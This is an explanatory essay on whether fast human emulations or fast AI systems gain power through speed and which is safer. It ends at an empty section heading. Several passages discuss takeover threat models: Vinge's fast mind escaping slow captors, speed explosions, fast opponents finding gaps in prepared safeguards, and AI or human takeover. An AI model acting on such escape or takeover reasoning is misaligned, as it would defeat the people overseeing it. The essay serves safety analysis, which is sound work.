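# Fast Human Emulations and Fast AI Systems: How Their Speed Gives Them Power, and Whether Human Origin Makes It Safer

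## What a fast mind is and how speed becomes power

A fast mind is a mind that runs on a computer and thinks many times faster than a biological human. It could be a software copy of a particular person's brain, run on fast hardware, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that copies nobody. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) calls both digital minds and surveys the advantages they might have over people, beginning with hardware and speed. Writers have worried about such advantages for decades, and they disagree about whether a fast mind copied from a human would be any safer than one that was not.

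### Emulations and de novo AI

An emulation is software that reproduces how one particular human brain works, closely enough to behave as that person would. Many writers call it an "upload" or "em". Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, describes the usual proposal, which is to scan slices of the brain, combine the images into a detailed three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections, add computational models of how those parts work, and run the result on a large enough computer.

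In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

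De novo AI is AI that people design or train without copying any particular brain. It includes today's language models, even though they learn from human writing and reproduce much human behaviour. Neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without reproducing any individual's, falls between emulations and de novo AI.

People all over the world use de novo AI systems every day, but no human emulation exists. Nobody has emulated even a fruit fly, as the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* in September 2026, after videos of a "fly brain" playing computer games spread online. The videos relied on a real wiring map that covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware. The map records how many connections run between neurons but omits much else that a faithful model needs, such as the exact strength and delay of each connection.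 The fly in the best-known video had learned a single music track and made little use of what it "saw".

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put human emulation "likely a few decades away". Claims about fast emulations are therefore about a machine nobody has built, whereas researchers can test many claims about fast AI on systems already running.

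### Measuring speed

A mind's speedup factor is how many times faster it thinks than a biological human doing the same thinking. Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind gets done, and it equals calendar time multiplied by the speedup factor. The term "subjective" doesn't imply that the mind feels anything.

| Speedup factor | Subjective time in one second | In an eight-hour day | In a full calendar day |
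|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 seconds | 8.8 hours | 26.4 hours |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 16.7 minutes | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 9.1 years | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 913 years | 2,740 years |

At 1,000 times human speed, a mind does about 2.7 years of round-the-clock thinking in one calendar day. If it asks a person a question and the person takes one second to reply, it has waited the equivalent of nearly 17 minutes. At 10,000 times human speed, it does 80,000 hours of thinking in an eight-hour day. That is about nine years of round-the-clock thinking, or a forty-year career at 2,000 hours a year.

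The best-known illustrations come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds, write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and, if a human friend dropped a teacup, watch it fall for several hours. These figures are mostly right. At that speed, ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds, and an afternoon would be equivalent to about five years. Several hours is too long for the teacup, since a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, or about an hour and a quarter for the emulation.

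The speedup factor has a clear meaning for an emulation, because the software goes through the same thinking as the original brain at a different speed. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) gives the example of an upload running a thousand times faster than the original brain. Through a video camera, it would see the outside world slowed down a thousandfold. A de novo AI has no original to compare it with, so one can only time it and a person on the same task. The ratio may be enormous for one task and unremarkable for another, so a single speedup factor for such a system is always a simplification. The factors in the table show what speed would mean; how fast either kind of mind could actually run is a separate question.

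### One fast mind, many minds, better minds

Speed is only one of the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom's book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence, as the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* entry summarises his definition, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter, so it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

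Serial speed is how quickly a single mind completes steps that must follow one another, and adding more minds does not increase it. A thousand people working for a day and one person working for a thousand days both do a thousand days of work, but they are not interchangeable when one step has to wait for another. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who runs at ten times normal speed will find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time will find it only slightly sooner than one.

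Sotala gives the rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish the job faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine-tenths of a project can be divided among workers, a thousand workers finish it 9.9 times as fast as one. Even a million workers can't reach ten times, because the remaining tenth still takes just as long. One worker with a speedup factor of 1,000 finishes the whole project 1,000 times as fast, provided that no step waits on anything outside the worker's head. Adding workers does let a group attempt a larger project in the same time, but that is a different gain from finishing a given project sooner.

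The guide concludes that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well. It considers one counterexample, the variety of knowledge and approaches in a group, and answers that a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. That answer seems hasty if the fast mind is a copy of one person, because a thousand extra years wouldn't give that person someone else's instincts, and their blind spots may well remain for as long as the mind exists.

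A comment thread under the guide gives a stronger reason to doubt that output grows in step with thinking time. One commenter informally estimated, from four lists of significant advances, that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, because researchers can read only so much of one another's work. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Nobody in the thread had data that could decide between the two explanations, which have different consequences for a single fast researcher. It would not have thousands of colleagues to keep up with, but it would still find discoveries getting harder, and would reach that point sooner than other researchers.

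Quality is harder still to replace with time. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, distinguished speed from quality in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a sped-up human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience. It presumably would not, because speed multiplies what a mind can already do. People, unlike dogs, can do research, including research on how to think better. Bostrom therefore holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. If he is right, a mind that is at first only faster than ours could eventually think better than we do as well.

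### From speed to power

Speed-based power is the ability to get one's way over slower agents by having more thinking time per unit of calendar time. Extra thinking time gives a mind power only if the mind uses it, and the literature describes four main ways of doing so.

The simplest way to turn speed into power is to plan more before each move. In a discussion under Critch's *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, one commenter describes a superfast mind of ordinary human ability talking on the telephone. Before every sentence it considers the wording from several angles and perhaps checks a fact, yet the person at the other end hears an immediate answer. The mind has this advantage without needing to be cleverer than that person. Vinge used the same advantage to argue against keeping a fast mind locked up. He wrote that if you were confined to your house by masters who thought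 a million times more slowly than you, you could surely come up with a way out over a period of years. Three years of planning would take about a minute and a half of the masters' time.

Sotala expects speed to help most in time-critical decisions. Another commenter on Critch's post gives the example of a military drone that must wait for a human operator to confirm each target. That wait is the bottleneck, and an AI in full control of the drone would remove it. The commenter adds that the drone itself would fly no faster.

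In a race, even a small speed advantage can be enough to win. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year, and concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources. Real rivals are seldom so evenly matched, and a richer or better-placed one could make up for losing a month, though hardly for losing most of the year. Critch's readers discuss a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side can act on only four days a year but has a very secure room to deliberate in. The secure room does not seem to help much against a speed disadvantage of about ninety to one.

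The last way is to finish research first, and that research can itself produce more speed. In what Sotala calls a speed explosion, fast digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation sooner. Suppose that the researchers start at human speed and each doubling of speed takes them two years of subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the series adds up to four years, by which point the speed would in theory be infinite. In practice, Sotala says, the process would continue only until it met a barrier or bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. *Superintelligence 6* reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects slower processes to become the bottleneck quickly. Even if the process stalled after a few doublings, its owner could be well ahead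 of everyone who had not begun.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who turned relatively small advantages in technology and planning into dominance. Their conquests also owed much to smallpox and local allies, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems about how large a lead would be decisive. It does support the more modest claim that one group can dominate another without being a different kind of creature.

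All of these advantages depend on one party's speedup factor divided by the other's. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has a large advantage over unaided humans, but an AI running at 10,000 times human speed is ten times faster than the emulation. Two rivals who both run at 1,000 times have no speed advantage over each other, though both are far faster than the humans watching them. Critch asks people to imagine AI running ten million times faster than they do, so that humans look like plants to it. Several readers found that figure implausible, and one of them thought the argument would mostly hold at 100 times, where a one-second pause lasts a minute and forty seconds for the AI.

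Slow parties can also defend themselves by planning ahead. The reading-group guide notes that a large shop can respond to a thief as quickly as any individual can, because it worked out its procedures and posted its staff months earlier. Prepared rules and automatic safeguards can react at machine speed even when the people who wrote them cannot. But they cover only what those people foresaw, and a fast opponent can do a lot of searching for what they missed in a short time.

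The arithmetic is the same for an emulation and an AI built from scratch, so a thousandfold speedup gives either one 2.7 years of thinking time in a day. Sotala sees the main danger in a mind that has both more power than humanity and goals very different from humanity's. Speed supplies only the power, but origin might affect the goals. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from humanity, but still counts such a person as mostly aligned, meaning roughly that they would want what people want. Vinge suspected instead that a creature without humans' evolutionary past might turn out "much more benign", because evolution taught humans to treat competition as deadly.

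## The view that human origin makes a fast mind safer

Someone who emulates a person knows roughly what they will get, which is the reason Byrnes (2023) gives for wanting emulations in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. ("X-risk" is existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) A kind person should become a kind emulation and a reasonably clever person a reasonably clever one, whereas an AI built from scratch may have alien motives and abilities that nobody expected. Speeding up the emulation gives it more time to think, but people would still recognise its aims and weaknesses.

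Building a trustworthy de novo AI looks hard by comparison. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that its builders must find a way to give the AI any chosen set of values and must also express human values in a form it can use. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual tasks.) Eth asks how anyone would spell out fairness or happiness. An emulation needs neither step if the person it copies has decent values. Eth also thinks that small copying mistakes may do little harm, because brains tolerate small disturbances. He sees no reason to expect the same of a de novo AI.

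Language models have made expressing human values look easier than it did in 2017. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, points out that models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values and moral reasoning. But a system can describe fairness accurately without acting fairly. Giving an AI the values its makers choose is still a separate problem, and it is the one an emulation would avoid.

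### Bostrom's three benefits

In his 2014 book, Bostrom examines three reasons emulations might be safer than de novo AI and finds a weakness in each. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide from the reading group on the book, summarises his argument.

People might understand emulations better than they understand AI systems. We know roughly what a clever person can do in a year and what tempts people to cheat. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists could use existing methods to screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Bostrom objects that our experience is with ordinary people, and that we know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. He also notes that, unlike brains, an AI can be designed to be understood.

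Even without deliberate changes, an emulation might differ from its original in ways that matter. The 2026 memo notes that common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and that a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. If the emulation's rules for learning were slightly wrong, it might resemble its original after years on some drug, recognisably the same person but with a different temperament. The memo adds that researchers can see far more of the internal state of a language model than of a person. But an emulation is software too, and its operators could record everything in it, so this is a weaker point against emulations than it seems. In either case, a complete record would still leave operators far from knowing what the mind intends.

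Supporters value emulations most because they expect them to inherit human motives. Bostrom doubts that they would, and that this would be enough to make them safe. Copying someone's motives might take more detail than copying their ability to work, so an emulation could be good at its job and still lack some of what made the original person safe. He expects cruder versions of the technology to produce a distorted, only partly human mind before anyone could preserve a whole personality. Even a perfect copy would inherit human nature, and Bostrom is not convinced that human nature is a good template. Salamon concedes this point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk in favour of emulation based on joint work with Carl Shulman, by showing a picture of marching soldiers when she says that emulations would have our values.

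The doubt about detail seems the more troubling of the two, because the fault would be hard to notice. An employer who tests emulations on their work would find the incompetent ones, but would pass the competent ones even if they had become less compassionate.

The last of the three benefits is a slower takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to something far greater. Emulations might need so much computing power that little would be left when the first one ran. A de novo AI might need much less, and could then spread at once across hardware built before anyone had the software to use it. Bostrom calls this spare hardware a hardware overhang. Emulations would also be faster and more numerous than people without being much better at thinking. Eth adds that the brain's messy design would limit how quickly anyone could improve it.

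Bostrom replies that it is not clear the takeoff would be slower, or that a slower one would be better overall. A slower takeoff would give people more time to keep control, but it would also give rival projects time to catch up. That makes a multipolar outcome more likely, with several powers and none in charge, and Bostrom thinks this would probably be bad. The guide adds that there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress on emulation. The reason is presumably that an emulation missing an essential part may hardly work at all, so a single discovery could turn a failed experiment into a human-level worker.

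Two of the benefits also depend on leaving emulations unmodified. Psychologists are familiar with human minds, and the limits of those minds are supposed to slow the takeoff. But the owners of emulations would have strong reasons to improve them, and each improvement would make them less like the minds psychologists know and less bound by those limits.

### Emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI

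Comparing emulations only with de novo AI leaves out neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom and Eth both consider the most dangerous of the three. Eth explains why with a sketch that plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain. More brain-like designs are messier and so harder to align with whatever values their makers choose, which lowers safety along the whole range. A design very close to a particular brain already contains human values, which raises safety, but only near the most brain-like end. Together, these effects produce a J-shaped curve with neuromorphic AI at the bottom.

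| | De novo AI | Neuromorphic AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its makers do | Devise algorithms themselves | Borrow key features of the brain | Scan and model one person's brain |
| Giving it chosen values | Very hard | Harder, because the design is messier | Perhaps harder still |
| Human values it starts with | None by default | None that anyone can rely on | Those of the person |
| Eth's ranking for safety | Middle | Lowest | Highest |

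Eth's curve summarizes his reasoning and is not based on measurements. Much depends on how closely a system must copy the brain to inherit human values. If a rough copy is enough, much neuromorphic AI would also be safe. But if the copy must be nearly perfect, many systems that their makers called emulations would belong at the bottom of the curve. Today's language models are hard to place on it because they learned a great deal about people from human writing but don't resemble the brain in much detail.

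Eth accepts that de novo AI would probably follow emulations and eventually surpass them, because the brain's structure limits how far anyone can improve an emulation. He still prefers emulations first, partly because he thinks a bad emulation would be easier to stop than a bad de novo AI. He argues that the world already had seven billion human-level minds when he wrote, and none had taken it over. This comparison leaves out speed, since those people all thought at about the same rate. A dishonest emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be a greater threat than one more dishonest person.

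Eth's main reason is that emulations could do the dangerous work of building de novo AI better than we could. Society could choose intelligent and ethical people to upload, and he expects that the first emulations would on average be more ethical than the general population, because more people would want to upload their moral superiors than their moral inferiors. One reason to doubt this is that early scanning would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers might be unusually willing to take risks.

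Eth also draws on *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy run on emulated workers. Hanson expects most of them to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. He gives weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better at coordinating. All of these traits would help in making AI safe. But Eth expects employers to put profit ahead of any preference for ethical emulations, and tighter competition could lead firms to treat safeguards as a luxury. Eth answers that if a team of such capable emulations could not build a safe de novo AI, biological humans would be even less likely to do so.

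### Four thousand years of safety work

Salamon and Shulman also treat emulation as a stage that would soon lead to either de novo AI or a lasting halt to AI research, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones. Salamon thinks that going through this stage would probably make a good outcome more likely than going straight to AI.

Her best-known argument concerns an arms race. The United States built a nuclear bomb about four years before any other country. Suppose the front-runner in a race for AI has a similar lead, reaches emulation first, and has enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed. Over those four years, each emulation would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures, or 400 at 100 times human speed.

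The multiplication correctly gives the thinking time, but safety research also has to wait for things outside the researchers' heads. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the speedup factor in place of the number of processors and thinking as the only part of the work that goes faster. For emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead is equivalent to the following amounts of ordinary human progress.

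| Share of the work that is thinking | Speedup of the whole project | Value of a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 years |
| 90% | 9.9 | 40 years |
| 99% | 91 | 364 years |
| 99.9% | 500 | 2,000 years |
| 100% | 1,000 | 4,000 years |

Emulations would get the full benefit of 4,000 years only on work that is purely thinking. Mathematics comes closest, including proofs about how an AI of a given design would behave. Emulations could also read code, look for flaws in a security plan or draft rules for an AI project with little waiting. Eth adds that they could teach an AI human values by giving feedback on its behaviour. People give such feedback slowly, and fast emulations could give far more of it in the same calendar time.

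Training and testing an AI depend on computers that do not speed up with the researchers. At 1,000 times human speed, a training run that takes one month seems to last 83 years. According to the 2026 memo, some of the experiments that emulation itself requires cannot begin until laboratory-grown neurons have matured for one to three months, which would feel like 83 to 250 years to a fast emulation. Negotiating with a government of biological humans would feel even slower. Much of today's safety research is training and testing models, so the upper rows of the table probably describe it better than the last one.

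The table may be too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the mix of work fixed. Researchers with decades to think between results would design their experiments more carefully and might need fewer of them.

Salamon counts it as an advantage that computers would seem slow to emulations. She cites "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so to them computers would never seem to get faster. They could watch the AI programs they were testing more closely, with plenty of time to think about each step before the next result arrived. But they could still buy more computers, and a large enough collection of slow machines can also run a dangerous program.

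Even 40 extra years of research would help a great deal if the leader used them for safety. Salamon thinks emulation makes this more likely, because emulations are fairly well understood and people could prepare safety measures before the technology arrived. Emulations might also take a longer view than people, since they need not age and would already have lived through one technological upheaval. Still, the leader could spend the whole lead building a stronger AI, and would lose that lead once a rival had fast emulations of its own. The argument also rests on the assumption that the researchers' values would survive centuries of subjective time.

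### The second transition

If emulations come first, the arrival of de novo AI is a second transition. Bostrom gives several reasons why it should be milder than a direct jump from biological humans to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds around it. If an AI took one week to go from human ability to something far beyond it, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 19 years of subjective time to notice and respond. An AI should also be easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability. If the emulations were smarter than today's researchers, they would have a better chance of solving the control problem before the AI arrived. And the first group to develop emulations might gain a long enough lead to build AI without much disturbance from rivals.

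Most of these advantages belong to the emulations. Unaided humans would still experience the week as only a week, and they would have to rely on emulations to act for them. The second transition is therefore milder for biological humans only if the emulations still care what happens to humans, which again depends on the motives the emulations inherit.

Bostrom counters that two dangerous transitions may carry more risk than one. He expects de novo AI to be the most powerful kind in the end, so humanity will have to face its arrival at some point. If it arrives first and that transition goes well, emulations can follow without much further danger. If emulations arrive first, humanity faces the risks of both transitions. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk is unclear.

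A little algebra shows what has to be true for emulation first to be safer. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if de novo AI comes first, *e* the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *a* the chance of catastrophe when de novo AI arrives in a world that already has emulations. Going through emulation is safer when

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *a* < *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20 percent. If emulations bring a 5 percent risk of their own, the later risk from AI has to fall below 15.8 percent for the longer route to be worthwhile. If they bring a 15 percent risk, the later risk has to fall below 5.9 percent. Eth disagrees with Bostrom because he thinks that the arrival of emulations carries only a small part of the danger and that emulations would greatly improve what follows. Nobody has good estimates of any of the three numbers.

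*Superintelligence 27* lists the beliefs that would favour promoting emulation. They include pessimism about whether biological humans can solve the problem of controlling AI, and relatively little concern about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a multipolar outcome. Another is that emulation and de novo AI will arrive at about the same time, which presumably matters because a modest push could then decide which came first.

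### Whether emulation research produces dangerous AI first

Pushing for emulations might not produce them. Salamon says she is least certain about this part of her case. Emulation needs better hardware, better brain imaging and a better understanding of how neurons compute, and progress on any of these also speeds up brain-like AI.

A LessWrong essay uses this worry to argue that emulation research is net harmful. Its author accepts that a finished human emulation would be very valuable, but argues that some of the brain's parts and processes are much harder to model than others, so scientists will learn to reproduce the easier ones long before they can emulate the whole brain. Some of those will be part of what makes human intelligence powerful, and AI developers will build them into systems that have none of the human character that was supposed to make emulation safe. The author estimates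 that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would leave the world worse off, and thinks research is much more likely to stop in that range than to reach a full emulation.

Machine learning makes this worse, according to the essay. Researchers who cannot measure how some part of the brain works may train a neural network to replace it. Finding something that works is easier than finding what the human brain does, so each replacement adds ability without making the system any more human. The result might behave just like a person for thirty seconds, then gradually become stranger as its artificial learning rules took effect.

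The essay also considers two ways around the problem. One is for a single secret project to complete the whole task, but the author doubts that such a large effort could avoid leaks for so many years. The other is to copy a brain without understanding it. In practice, researchers would need to build and test models of small parts along the way, and anyone who knew how to copy a whole brain would also know how to copy a piece of its cortex, the outer layer that does much of our thinking.

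One commenter replied that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. The author answered that people want emulations because they expect them to have some decisive ability that AI lacks. If so, that ability will be running on a computer before the first emulation is complete, and others can copy it. This argument is strong against people who hope emulations will outthink AI. It is weaker against people who mainly want emulations they can trust, and it gets weaker as AI built from scratch improves, because AI developers then gain less from copying the brain.

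The 2026 memo puts the danger much lower. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The essay gives a less reassuring explanation for that small contribution, which is that brain research has so far produced little worth taking. Both could be right if $100 million is too little to get anyone near the dangerous results.

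The chance of getting neuromorphic AI by mistake can determine whether emulation is worth pursuing. Suppose again that going straight to de novo AI carries a 20 percent risk, that emulations carry a 5 percent risk, and that they reduce the later risk from AI to 10 percent. The emulation route then has a total risk of 14.5 percent. If neuromorphic AI would carry a 40 percent risk, the emulation route loses its advantage once the chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead exceeds about 22 percent. These numbers are also invented, but they show that even a moderate chance of producing neuromorphic AI can cancel the safety advantage of pursuing emulation.

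Eth's proposed solution is to speed up the development of nanoscale neural probes, which emulation needs more than neuromorphic AI does. These probes would be small enough to record what happens inside the connections between living neurons, in many places at once. Eth argues that emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing takes place inside cells. Electron microscopes can show the structure at that scale but destroy the brain, and MRI scanners are too coarse. Neuromorphic AI needs only general principles of how the brain works, because its designers can fill any gaps with other algorithms.

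Better probes would also help neuromorphic AI, and might bring it ahead of de novo AI. Eth thinks a few years' help is more likely to change the order of emulation and neuromorphic AI, because they rely on similar knowledge and would probably arrive close together. His case is weaker if emulation can do without probes. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in a 2008 roadmap that it can, using automated slicing and scanning combined with laboratory experiments.

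Byrnes thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from large learning systems, especially the cortex, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, supply innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion and friendship. He wants scientists to understand the drives first, because otherwise people will build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Emulations built without that understanding might be as clever as the people they copied but lack the drives that made those people safe.

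Byrnes therefore supports connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, like the weights of a trained neural network, and gives only indirect evidence of how the learning works. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, hundreds of small circuits each do a particular job, so their wiring is much more informative. By this reasoning, Eth's probes could be a poor choice, because they would record living circuits at work, perhaps while the brain was learning. Such recordings could reveal the learning methods that Byrnes would like to leave undiscovered for now.

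A reply under the LessWrong essay, apparently by Byrnes himself, applies this argument to the dispute. The commenter agrees that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably do harm, and defends only brain mapping. A few thousand groups of neurons are involved in innate drives, and researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, so at that rate the job would take centuries. A map would show which groups to study first. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), makes a similar case. It argues that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that these could help researchers design the reward functions that shape what an AI learns to pursue. Training on human ratings, by contrast, seems to change an AI's outward behaviour but not its internal drives.

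The essay's author doubts that brain mapping would help alignment much, and points out that emulating a whole person would also require mapping the cortex. The commenter thinks a complete map would add little to the tens of thousands of papers that already describe the cortex. Better maps of animal brains could help settle this disagreement, which is partly factual. If researchers learned a lot about drives from a complete map of a mouse's brain, but little that improved AI, Byrnes's position would look much stronger. Even then, nobody would know how to turn a circuit for compassion into a reward function that made an AI compassionate.

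Mapping the brain would not guarantee that emulation came before brain-like AI. In a later post, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes doubts that anyone could build an emulation without working out how the brain functions, though he tentatively associates the hope of doing so with Hanson. If Byrnes is right, scientists will know enough to build brain-like AI by the time they can build an emulation. He thinks that already having a complete map of a human brain might let emulation arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AI. With very good secrecy and some luck, emulations could then exist for a few years before brain-like AI did.

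De novo AI may leave no time for any of this. The 2026 memo predicts that AGI will arrive within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and that human emulation will take decades unless AGI helps to develop it. Even with that help, the memo estimates that the remaining laboratory work would take six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more realistically over a year. Emulations could then help with the arrival of superintelligence only if governments halted AI development until emulations were ready. The memo gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10 percent chance that world politics would allow such a moratorium, for a combined chance of 1 percent.

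The memo also works out how much earlier funding would help in that case. Assume that emulations take *T* months to build during the moratorium, that the moratorium has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and that earlier spending saves *d* months. The saving matters only if the collapse comes in those few months, which has a probability of about

*h* × *d* × e^(−*hT*).

This is greatest when *h* is 1/*T*, and then equals *d*/(e*T*). The memo estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives at most a 0.9 percent chance of making the difference, and it considers 0.3 percent more realistic. These are rough judgements about what money can achieve, and they don't address whether an emulation would be safer than an AI if both existed. A moratorium would also have to permit emulation research while banning other work on AGI, and the LessWrong essay counts emulation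 research as AGI research.

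## The view that fast humans could be as dangerous as fast AI, or worse

Copying a person also copies their faults. Bostrom doubts that human nature is a good template, and some writers go further and argue that a human with overwhelming power could be at least as dangerous as an AI with the same power. The basic reason, according to *3. Uploading* (part of a series on AI and ethics), is that uploads are not aligned with humans, or even with each other, because humans are not aligned with other humans. Most people's selfishness does limited damage because they depend on others, and others can stop them.

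Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* considers what might happen without those limits. A single upload that ran fast and copied itself could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson pictures some biological humans living at the margins of the new economy, on income from investments in upload companies. The article calls this too optimistic, because uploads that clever would probably find a way to take that income too. They could do this without being cruel, just by caring as little about biological humans as many people now care about strangers on another continent.

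### Davidson's argument

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) is the fullest statement of this view, though it is about people who use AI rather than emulations. In it, Tom Davidson compares an AI seizing control of the world with a person or small group using AI to do the same, and leans towards thinking the human takeover would be worse.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their characters. Nobody supervised human evolution with the aim of producing good behaviour, and natural selection favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Societies punish the cruder kinds of selfishness, and people have become nicer over time. But nobody can read another person's thoughts or watch them constantly, so ordinary life still rewards subtler selfishness. An AI developer has much more control. A language model first learns from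 a huge body of human writing, some of it malicious, and its developer then trains it by rewarding answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless. The developer can monitor what the model does during this training, and to some extent what it thinks.

Davidson thinks the models of early 2025 already live up to human moral standards better than people do, and he describes them as humble, cooperative and kind. In a discussion of an earlier version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter collected experiments in which language models played simple economic games. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with about 37 percent for people. In another, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had failed to cooperate once. The commenter added that the models had nothing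 to gain or lose. Those models are also several generations old, so the games are weak evidence of how an AI would behave with the world at stake.

People also seem more likely than AI systems to be deliberately cruel. An AI with strange goals might destroy people who were in its way, but Davidson sees no reason for it to torment them out of spite, and developers will try not to train it to do so. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, are less sure that AI would lack malevolent traits. Psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved because they sometimes helped the people who had them, so training AI agents against one another could favour similar behaviour.

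Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely clever, so it should avoid disastrous mistakes such as mishandling a threat from a rival. A human ruler might make such mistakes, although one who took an AI's advice could avoid them just as well.

This case is weakest where it extrapolates from chatbots, as Davidson acknowledges. He expects developers to train future systems largely on tasks that a program can score, such as writing software. Such training rewards steady progress, efficient use of resources and skipping anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might wish nobody any harm and still use much of the future for things that people would find worthless. Training would vary by industry, so an AI that counsels or teaches would get plenty of training in kindness, while one that runs a warehouse might get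 very little. Davidson suggests training a software-writing AI inside a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them as well as whether its code works.

### Which steps apply to an emulated person

Some of this reasoning transfers directly to emulations, and some of it depends on how the emulated person came to have power.

| Step in Davidson's argument | Does it hold for an emulation? |
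|---|---|
| Evolution and ordinary life reward selfishness | Yes, because the emulation starts with a brain that both have shaped |
| Developers can choose what they reward in training | Mostly no, though they can choose whom to copy |
| People are more prone to sadism and revenge | Yes |
| People who seize power are worse than average | Only if the emulated person went looking for power |
| A mind able to take over would avoid stupid mistakes | Partly, because speed adds time to think but not talent |

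The fourth row matters most. The human ruler Davidson describes must want power badly enough to take it. An emulated person might never have wanted power, and might gain it only because someone else chose them and ran them on fast hardware. That person could be no worse than average, but a billionaire who paid to be the first upload would be closer to Davidson's ruler.

Emulations would also escape some of the limits on human rulers. Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that even Stalin had to sleep, wanted affection, would eventually die and had only one body, which other people could harm. Others replied that a ruler with powerful AI could get around most of these limits. An emulation could do so more easily. A faithful copy might still need sleep, but at 1,000 times human speed, eight hours of sleep would take 29 seconds. An emulation also would not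 have to age or die. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a 2022 review by Benjamin Hilton, warns that digital people could therefore lock in their values for a very long time and, in the worst cases, a stable totalitarian regime.

### Judging only those who seize power

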